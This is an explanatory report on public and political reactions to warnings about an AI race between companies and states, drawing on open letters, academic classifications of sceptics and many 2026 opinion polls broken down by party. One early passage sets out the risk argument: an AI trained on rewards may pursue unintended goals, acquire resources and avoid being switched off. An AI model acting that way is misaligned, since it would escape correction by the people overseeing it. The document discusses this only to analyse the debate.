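# How the public receives warnings about an AI arms race, and why they are dismissed or ridiculed

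## What warnings about an AI race say, and what counts as dismissing them

Race warnings are public claims that competition between companies, or between states, is making the development of artificial intelligence (AI) dangerous, and that someone should restrain it. Researchers, campaigners and heads of AI companies have made such claims for more than a decade. The companies include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind, and the states are chiefly the United States and China. In most accounts, they are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent humans, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Many people who give the warnings also speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent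 loss of humanity's prospects.

### The argument, step by step

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a short example of such a warning. The statement, released in July, has 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Its warning has three steps.

The argument begins with the claim that AI may become dangerous. The signatories fear that once AI automates AI research, capabilities will outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why control might fail. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they like, but they learn little from this about why the system behaves that way. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and then lead to different behaviour later. Almost any goal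 is easier to reach if the system has more resources and nobody switches it off, so a capable system could do great harm without malice. Rendall and colleagues don't treat any of this as inevitable.

The next part of the warning is that competition discourages safety work. Rendall and colleagues write that AGI is faster and easier to build if the builder ignores safety. A company that spends six extra months checking a model therefore gives its rivals six months to gain on it. Racing also shortens the time the whole world has to work on the problem, makes rivals less willing to share safety research, and encourages secrecy. This pattern, in which each developer or state cuts safety effort because it fears falling behind, is usually called race dynamics.

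The last step is that no one can safely stop alone. A company that pauses by itself loses its place, and the danger remains because the others carry on. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A government can bind all the companies on its own territory, but nobody stands above governments in the same way. (Game theorists have built models of this situation, and the results depend a good deal on what the players believe about the danger.)

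The signatories request less than the argument might suggest. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools with which the world *could* slow down. Anthropic's chief executive goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. His plan closely follows the last step of the argument. Anthropic commits on its own only to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which doesn't limit the rate of progress. The plan limits that rate only through coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then worldwide.

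### Three races under one name

People use "AI arms race" for three kinds of competition, which differ in their evidence and remedies. Companies compete for customers and investors. States may race to build AGI, believing that whoever has it first will dominate the rest. Armed forces compete to put AI into weapons and command systems.

The commercial race is the easiest to document, since the companies describe it themselves, and ordinary national law could slow much of it. Whether states are racing is much more contested. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also point out that Washington had repeatedly loosened its own controls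 on chip exports, which would be odd if it were racing. They fear that China will start racing if the story takes hold, so saying that states are not in an AI race can itself be a warning.

Military AI poses dangers even without superintelligence. Faster automated warfare leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A military officer could worry about these dangers and still dismiss warnings of an AI takeover as silly.

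### The same picture, used to argue for speed

People who argue for racing to win cite the same rivals and the same fear of falling behind as people who warn about a race, but conclude that development must not slow. President Trump's version of the argument is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

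Some people who make this argument take the danger seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would make the world safer. The United States could "cash in" part of the lead to take time to make superintelligence safe, then negotiate an international regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that China would have to let the United States pull ahead, and that Washington would have to use its lead for safety, in which the Trump administration has shown little interest. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home as easily as it could restrain one abroad.

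Both sides can accept that the technology is dangerous and that stopping alone would hurt whoever does it. They disagree about whether an agreement with the rival is possible, and whether losing to the rival would be worse than losing control of the machines. People don't divide neatly into two camps. Amodei wants to slow down, but in the same essay he also wants to preserve the American lead and worries about leaving AI to authoritarian powers. Trump has never denied that there is a race. When he attacked the warnings in September 2026, one of his complaints was that a slowdown would squander America's lead over China, according to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

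### What people call dismissal

With this much packed into one warning, there are many ways to turn it down, and some of them aren't dismissive at all.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied reasoned disagreement about AI risk among guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running technology interview show, from 2018 to early 2026. They used language models to break each argument into premises, sorted the premises by type (current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions, values), and compared optimists with pessimists pair by pair to find where their reasoning first split. On existential risk, beliefs about causes made up 40 percent of these root disagreements and forecasts 26 percent, both well above their share of the premises. Current facts made up only 19 percent and values 11 percent. In one pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman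 Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

That is decent evidence that much prominent scepticism is ordinary disagreement about the future. But the speakers were all guests of one interviewer, the method can't show why they said what they did, and the topic was existential risk in general, with racing only a part of it.

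The race warning bears directly on one reasoned objection, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten anyone, humans would have to build it, automate the economy that supplies it, and perhaps give it access to weapons, and they could refuse at each point. The psychologist Steven Pinker's short version is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could do more at the later checkpoints than the argument assumes, for instance by manipulating people. If the race warning is right, the earlier checkpoints are unreliable too, because they only help if whoever reaches them can stop without falling too far behind.

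A person can also accept the danger but reject the remedy. Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He would have counted as a sceptic of the 2023 warning, though he now issues a similar one.

Indifference is harder to observe. Some people think the danger is too remote to worry about, and a well-known line compares it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The usual reply is that humanity is already building the technology without asking how people will survive it. Others agree with the warnings when asked but do nothing, or doubt that anything can be done. When asked about regulation in September 2026, the Republican senator Rick Scott pointed out that Congress hadn't managed to pass a budget. His answer expressed resignation rather than disbelief.

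In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) collected examples of ridicule from the preceding years, including "technopanic", "nerd Apocalypse" and "AI weenies". The most common mocking label now is "doomer", for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. Someone who mocks a warning may also have reasons for rejecting it.

Critics who make the motive charge attack the warner's interests without answering the warning. Amodei reports that Anthropic's advocacy gets it accused of hype and of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve oneself, for example by shutting out smaller rivals. Vice President JD Vance told reporters that he felt a "bit weird" about AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A listener who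 can't check a claim has some reason to ask who profits from it, but the answer can't show that the claim is false.

People may believe a warning even if they distrust the person giving it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, quotes Amodei's sentence about a commercial race to the bottom and answers "Yes, absolutely". He objects instead to letting the head of the company that is winning the race decide how fast it should go. A survey that asked only whether he trusts Anthropic would not show that he agrees with the warning.

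A final reply is that other harms matter more. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees talk of extinction as a diversion by people who are investing in AI, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks it takes attention from "things that are really important right now". Such critics are usually more concerned about biased systems, misinformation and lost privacy. The journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls coverage of AI doomsday warnings a misdirection from the collapse of American public-interest regulators.

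Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claim that one concern crowds out the other. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, the group behind a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues grant that some trade-offs are real. The critics who make this claim may also share much of the race warning. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, one of the main texts of this school, complained that doomsday talk fuels a race between nations to develop AI.

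### Classifications drawn up by the worried

Most published classifications of the sceptics come from people who think the sceptics are wrong. Yampolskiy's 2021 survey, which he describes as the first of its kind, lists more than thirty objections in six categories: priorities (it's too far off), technical (we can always turn it off), AI safety (nobody can do the research yet), ethical (let the smarter beings win), biased (safety work slows us down) and miscellaneous. The survey is useful as a catalogue of objections, but much less useful as a description of the people who raise them.

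He defines AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk", adapting the wording from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. By using the words "unwarranted" and "consensus", he assumes from the start that sceptics are wrong. His evidence for a consensus is open letters and the growth of a research community that exists because its members are worried. Yet when sceptics reply that most AI researchers aren't worried, he answers that nobody gets to vote on scientific facts. His types of sceptic are people without expertise, people with the wrong expertise, professional doubters, people who haven't read the literature, people who have misunderstood it, and people with a conflict of interest, whom he compares to tobacco and oil companies. He doesn't include people who know the arguments and find them weak.

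Yampolskiy calls the sceptics smart and ethical, and he concedes that "skepticism" is the reasonable word for doubts about superintelligence, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. This undermines much of the comparison with climate denial, since climate scientists could point to a measured record of warming. Later developments have counted against several objections on his list, such as the claims that no path leads from current AI to AGI or that AI can't improve itself. Amodei describes AI helping to build its successors across the industry. Making a wrong forecast in 2021 does not make someone a denier, though.

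In their survey *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sensibly separate denialists, who reject the danger outright, from sceptics, who accept some risk but doubt its extent. They sort both groups' objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". They promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later admit that they can't in good faith judge whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive.

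A further problem for race warnings is that these schemes deal almost entirely with the first step, whether AI is dangerous. Yampolskiy's scheme includes competition as the worry that careless groups will reach human-level AI faster and more cheaply, which he classifies as a biased objection. The same worry is the second step of the race warning and is also central to the race-to-win argument.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell's rougher division, which Yampolskiy quotes, applies more widely. He says that some people deny the problem, some deflect from it, and some offer an instant solution. Koçak and colleagues record where two arguments diverge without judging who is right. Sceptics' views may be hard to classify partly because, as Swoboda and colleagues observe, sceptics have mostly argued in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and seldom in journals, so anyone classifying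 their views has had to work from fragments.

### Who is doing the dismissing

Any claim that the warnings are often dismissed needs to specify who dismisses them, because what is true of one audience may be false of another. The general public mostly answers pollsters' questions. Party leaders have supporters to hold together and policies to defend. Investors and company heads, including the chief executives who now ask for restraint, have money at stake whichever side they take. Academics argue over mechanisms and forecasts, and journalists decide whose alarm or mockery gets a headline.

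In September 2026, Trump told a conference of technology executives and investors that fear of an AI takeover was a "hoax". ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* reported his remarks alongside a University of Maryland study in which 85 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted a government agency to regulate and monitor AI. People can want a regulator without believing that a race could end in catastrophe, but polls that ask about the danger itself also find most Americans worried. The usual explanations for dismissal are party politics, distrust of the companies and a reputation for alarmism. Each would lead us to expect a sceptical public, but the loudest scorn is coming from the president and his allies in the technology industry.

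## Opinion polls on whether people believe the warnings

In September 2026, the month of Trump's "hoax" remark, at least six polling organisations asked Americans about AI. Most respondents took the danger seriously, and far more wanted developers to slow down than to speed up. The size of these majorities depends a good deal on the question, and on some questions there is no majority.

### How many people think AI could destroy humanity

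The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026. Interviewers asked adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Seventy-three percent were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent), while 14 percent were not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all. But people can worry about things they think unlikely, such as a house fire, so the answers don't show how many expect a catastrophe.

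The London firm Public First instead asked how large the risk was, in an online poll of 2,064 American adults for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. In total, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, and Harris voters were somewhat more worried than Trump voters. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. "Moderate" might mean one chance in three to one person and one in fifty to another. Even the strongest answer is unclear, because Landymore describes the same 17 percent as almost certain that AI *could* wipe everyone out, which is a much weaker belief.

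In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October, 62 percent of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The pollsters asked only whether such a catastrophe is possible.

The numbers fall by about half when agreeing requires more confidence. Ipsos also polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and *The Washington Post* on 9–13 October, and 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, and 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

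Roughly 60 to 75 percent of Americans worry about an AI catastrophe or think one is possible, while a quarter to a third think it likely or see a high risk. People can believe the warnings without holding the stronger view. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Someone who accepted that estimate could still have told *The Argument*'s pollsters that extinction was unlikely.

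Extinction is also far from the danger people see most often. In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 percent of it eliminating many jobs, and 62 percent of people losing the ability to make their own decisions. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. *Pacing the Frontier* warns mainly about losing control of AI systems. Much of the public worries more about other harms, though both kinds of harm are reasons for caution.

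### Whether the samples can be trusted

Public First and Reuters/Ipsos both questioned people online, and online polls vary in quality. The main danger is the opt-in panel, which anyone can join. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, describes an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3 percent agreed.

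Roser therefore compared only surveys with random samples, choosing five from 2026: Pew (3,488 adults), Gallup with Bentley University (3,270), Quinnipiac (1,397), the Annenberg Public Policy Center (1,320) and the October Ipsos poll. Their questions differed, but in all five more people were negative about AI than positive. The answer options changed the numbers. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did, while 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited. Ipsos offered no middle answer, and 57 percent called AI bad for society while 42 percent called it good.

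Most of these questions are about AI in general. Quinnipiac's 73 percent on human survival is higher than any figure in the online polls. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, so online sampling doesn't seem to explain the worry.

### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 55 percent said that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing. The remaining third weren't sure or didn't answer. Supporters of a slowdown far outnumbered opponents but were only a little over half of the public, at a time when 69 percent said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for one.

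In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC from 24 to 28 September, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Seven months earlier, Pew asked nearly the same question but let people say they weren't sure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent said too quickly, 19 percent the right pace and 2 percent too slowly, while 16 percent were unsure. If the "not sure" option explains why fewer people gave the other two answers, some of those who seem content with the pace don't have a view on it.

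Support for a pause varies much more from poll to poll. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured stopping immediately until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In Public First's poll, 48 percent supported a pause, 31 percent favoured carrying on and 22 percent didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four options in September, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent chose to slow down.

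The polls probably differ more because of their questions than because people changed their minds. Some people agree with almost any proposal that sounds reasonable, so asking whether they support a pause tends to find high support. Support is lower when they must choose between a pause and continued benefits, and many who would otherwise pick the pause choose a slowdown if that is also offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, based on a poll of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September.

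The most popular remedy is even milder. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9 percent opposed it. The pollsters mentioned the slowdown but not its size, and hardly anyone opposes safety standards in the abstract.

### The same questions in six countries

Public First also polled Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany for Politico in September. The Romanian news site Digi24 reports that more than half of adults in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, rising to nearly two-thirds in the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Canada. Support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in the United Kingdom. In most of the countries this was a plurality, though Digi24 calls it a majority. Between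 30 and 40 percent wanted to continue for the sake of "significant benefits".

The option of a pause included the statement that AI is already good enough, so someone satisfied with today's chatbots could have chosen it without fearing AI.

Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told Politico that the results fit the pattern of a classic technology panic, with few bad effects so far and a lot of fear about the future. He noted that in every country except Spain at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI, and he predicted that people would fear it less as they gained experience with it.

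American data give him little support so far. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans were worried about AI in August, as were 48 percent of those who use it every day. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier release from March with the same title, reports that 50 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, against 31 percent of those who knew hardly anything. Each poll measured opinion at only one time, and neither question was about extinction. But if unfamiliarity were the main cause of the fear, people who use AI heavily or say they know a lot about it should be much calmer than everyone else, and these polls don't show that.

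The six countries are all Western, so the poll doesn't measure public opinion in China, the rival in most arguments about a race between states. *What does the public think about AI?*, an earlier review of polling, found mixed evidence on whether people were more positive or negative about AI, and cautioned against generalising its findings.

### Choosing between safety and winning

A person can fear AI and still want their own country to build it first, so poll questions about racing should be considered separately. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of respondents chose safe and responsible development as more important for the United States, and 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

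Earlier polls that offered a similar choice got similar results. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters in a sample of 1,001 preferred a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which advocates slower development, polled 1,040 Americans. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be first. The careful option in that poll included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which must have made people more likely to choose it.

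All these questions force a choice that people who argue for racing to win don't accept. Respondents who agree with Aschenbrenner that a lead allows time for safety have no good answer to pick. Most Americans in the CBS poll wanted AI development to slow, and most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. A forced choice can hide that people hold both views, which are compatible and together come close to Amodei's position.

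AP-NORC avoided the problem by asking about each goal separately. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Safety still ranked well ahead, as it did in the forced-choice polls. But the share who rated competing with China this highly was about twice the 23 percent who put staying ahead first in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

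In the six-country poll, 53 percent of respondents in Canada and the United Kingdom said they would accept their country falling behind others in AI if that meant putting safety first. Neither country is leading, so they have less to lose than Americans do. Nearly half of Trump's voters said that the United States shouldn't let itself fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

Americans' caution probably doesn't come from confidence in an easy victory. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that only 15 percent were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American technological competitiveness, conducted the survey.

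*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) came closer to asking about the race itself as a danger. It asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts to rate how likely and how damaging 18 possible harms would be, including an AI arms race. Voters rated the harms as likelier and worse than the experts did, and a larger share of them wanted development to slow. Voters who thought geopolitical harms were likely also tended to think catastrophes such as the collapse of civilisation were likely, but the experts' answers showed no such link. This could mean that voters think international rivalry could lead to disaster, or just that some people give high ratings to everything. The experts may not be typical of their field, since only 120 of the 8,000 invited took part.

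None of these polls included a question about the middle step of the race warning, that competition makes developers cut safety work. The nearest evidence is that 73 percent of respondents in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and half of those in the Future of Life Institute's survey expected developers to build AI at the level of human experts with minimal safeguards. But few of the institute's respondents thought that superhuman AI would quickly follow, which is the outcome feared by people who warn about recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI, which then does the same).

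### The trend since 2023

The longest series of polls comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that 37 percent were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. The share jumped to 52 percent in 2023, the first year after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since.

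On other measures, concern about AI has risen more recently. In Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. Semafor reports that attitudes in the Bentley-Gallup surveys improved for two years before worsening in 2026, when the share who said AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent. In the Fox poll of December 2025, 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years.

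The figures above are about AI in general. On catastrophe, Reuters/Ipsos found 62 percent in October 2026, roughly the same as in August 2025. Two polls are too few to show a trend, but they suggest that the well-publicised warnings of September 2026 reached a public that was already worried and changed few minds. Trump's dismissal of the warnings didn't visibly change many either. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life were also steady, with 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September.

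### Whether the worry affects anything

Despite this concern, few people rank AI among their top political issues. In *The Argument*'s poll, only 6 percent of voters named it as one of their two most important issues. 25 percent of all voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but did not name it, and only about 2 percent both expected extinction and named it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. The result is more credible because Bores had reason to want AI to rank higher.

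Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" is too strong, because a list of two leaves no room for a third concern, and someone struggling with rent may put rent first without being indifferent to extinction. Still, it's odd to think that something will probably kill everyone and not rank it above ordinary politics. Many of these voters may have formed their opinion about extinction when the pollster asked, and seldom think about it otherwise.

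People also tend to expect the harm to fall on others. In the October Ipsos poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally. Quinnipiac found in March that 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 69 percent of employed people weren't concerned about losing their own. Worry doesn't keep people away from the technology either. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbot use was growing at Pew's last count even as views of AI tilted negative.

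These polls offer little evidence that fear of catastrophe changes votes. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither, so a worried voter would have no obvious party to choose. Data centres did become an issue in the 2026 midterm campaigns, and in March Americans opposed having one in their own community by 65 to 24 percent. When Quinnipiac asked the opponents why, they chose electricity costs, water use and noise, but the poll offered only those three reasons, so we can't tell whether some also wanted to hold back AI.

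Jain thinks opinion could harden quickly if the danger became concrete, and draws a comparison with the 2022 ruling that overturned *Roe v. Wade* and ended the constitutional right to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. Jain also says anyone who claims to know the political consequences of AI is lying.

### How many people dismiss the warnings, and who they are

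Between a fifth and a quarter of American adults dismiss the danger itself. In Public First's poll, 22 percent saw little or no risk to humanity, and in Quinnipiac's, 25 percent weren't concerned about it, including 11 percent who weren't concerned at all. Often, fewer people oppose restraint. Only 13 percent called a slowdown bad and 9 percent opposed mandatory safety standards, although 31 percent would rather continue than pause. The 23 percent who put staying ahead before safety should be counted separately, since some of them may take the danger seriously.

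Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults has the fullest breakdown of who is unworried. The question was about AI in general, not human survival, so it is only a rough guide to who dismisses talk of extinction.

| Group | Not so concerned or not concerned at all about AI |
|---|---|
| All adults | 18% |
| Men | 25% |
| Women | 12% |
| Four-year college degree | 14% |
| No four-year degree | 20% |
| Born 1997–2008 | 21% |
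| Born 1981–1996 | 17% |
| Born 1965–1980 | 18% |
| Born 1946–1964 | 16% |
| Born 1928–1945 | 23% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 20% |
| $50,000–$100,000 | 15% |
| $100,000–$200,000 | 16% |
| Over $200,000 | 23% |

The clearest difference is between men and women, and it appears in other polls too. In the Fox poll, men were more likely than women to favour forging ahead. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports that an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken from 27 February to 3 March 2026, found men over 50 and upper-class voters the most favourable to AI. Even they were almost evenly split, with a net rating of plus 2.

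The education gap is smaller, with people without a degree somewhat more likely to be unconcerned than those with one. Among people who said they knew hardly anything about AI, 26 percent were unconcerned, compared with 21 percent of those who said they knew a great deal and 15 percent of everyone in between.

Younger people seem to dislike AI more than older people do, but they aren't consistently keener on slowing it down. In the October Ipsos poll, 65 percent of those under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. In the AP-NORC poll, 70 percent of people under 30 thought that AI was moving too fast, against 60 percent of those aged 60 and over. In YouGov's (2026) poll for *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June, however, 28 percent of adults under 45 said that the pace was about right, against 18 percent of older people. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want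 Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 91 percent of baby boomers, 74 percent of Generation Z and 63 percent of millennials wanted companies to get AI right even if it took longer.

The investors, executives and officials who mock the warnings most loudly are too few to show up in a sample of one or two thousand people, so polls can't show why they hold their view. Polls can measure how many ordinary Americans share it.

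## Surveys of voters and legislators by party

Polls give only limited evidence that Republicans account for most of the people who dismiss warnings about an AI race, or that Republicans became more dismissive as their leaders did. Both would be likely if party loyalty were the main reason for dismissal. In September 2026, about six in ten Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A gap between left and right has opened on that question since 2023, mainly because people on the left became more worried. Party matters more when pollsters ask how fast AI should develop, and most when they ask who can be trusted to deal with it.

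### How the gap opened

In an August 2023 YouGov poll reported by the radio station WIOD, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

YouGov has since asked a similar question, this time dividing people by ideology. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this. By September 2026, the figures were 61 percent and 44 percent. The small change among conservatives does not fit the view that Republicans have learned to scoff at such warnings. Fox News also found that worry about AI in general grew more among liberals, rising 13 points in the two years to December 2025, compared with 7 points among all voters.

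On Pew's question about AI in daily life, by contrast, Republicans were at first the more worried party. Tech Brew (2025) puts the gap at about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the gap had closed by June 2025, when 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. The Republican figure had fallen 9 points since 2023, and the Democratic figure had risen 5.

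The parties' levels of concern may have matched only briefly, as Republicans' fell and Democrats' rose, though many people took the match as a new consensus. The Republican fall fits the loyalty explanation, since Trump returned to office between the surveys and favoured faster development. The Democratic rise fits it less well, because Democrats' concern had already gone from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023, under a Democratic president, so opposition to Trump can't account for most of the rise.

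### What each party's voters said in September 2026

Four polls from that month give party figures. In the Politico poll, Public First grouped respondents by their 2024 vote. *Trump and AI* (2026) is an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from 15 and 16 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the party split in the AP-NORC poll.

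| Answer | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | The Blaze |
| There is a significant risk that it will | 26% | 17% | The Blaze |
| There is a moderate risk that it will | 29% | 27% | The Blaze |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
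| Development should pause | 58% | 44% | The Blaze |
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | Los Angeles Times |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI | 4% | 40% | *Trump and AI* |

The gap between the parties on whether AI is dangerous depends on how serious a danger the question specifies. In July the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. When YouGov's threshold was "very serious", the gap was 24 points. These results could both be true if nearly everyone sees some risk but Democrats think it's larger. Oddly, though, the parties were level again in the share who thought catastrophe almost certain.

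Roughly four in ten Trump voters and three in ten Harris voters didn't see even a moderate risk to humanity, including those who weren't sure. How someone voted is therefore a rather weak predictor of whether they dismiss the danger.

The parties differ more on whether to slow down AI development. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll, the same share of each party preferred careful development to racing ahead. In the December 2025 Fox poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favour forging ahead, although most still wanted caution. In September 2026, Harris voters preferred a pause to carrying on by 30 points, and Trump voters by only 4.

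Some of those Trump voters presumably believe AI is dangerous but still oppose a pause. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate economic growth and competing with countries like China as highly important. Those priorities give even someone who fears AI a reason to oppose a pause, the same reason people give for racing to win. The question about safety and innovation mentioned neither China nor any downside of being careful, which may be why the parties were only 7 points apart on it.

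### Whom each party trusts to act

The parties differ most when a question names a government or a politician. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. For the European Union, the figures were 33 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats, so more Democrats trusted the EU than the United States. Pew asked these questions two months into Trump's second term, and the answers very likely depended in part on who was president.

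The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. Its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), found that AI regulation divided the parties least, but they were still 65 points apart on it, with 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans saying Harris would have done better. On immigration, inflation and the economy, the gaps were 75 or 76 points. A question that names the two candidates mostly measures which one people prefer. It is more telling that 22 percent of each party thought the two would have done about the same on AI, compared with 6 or 7 percent on immigration.

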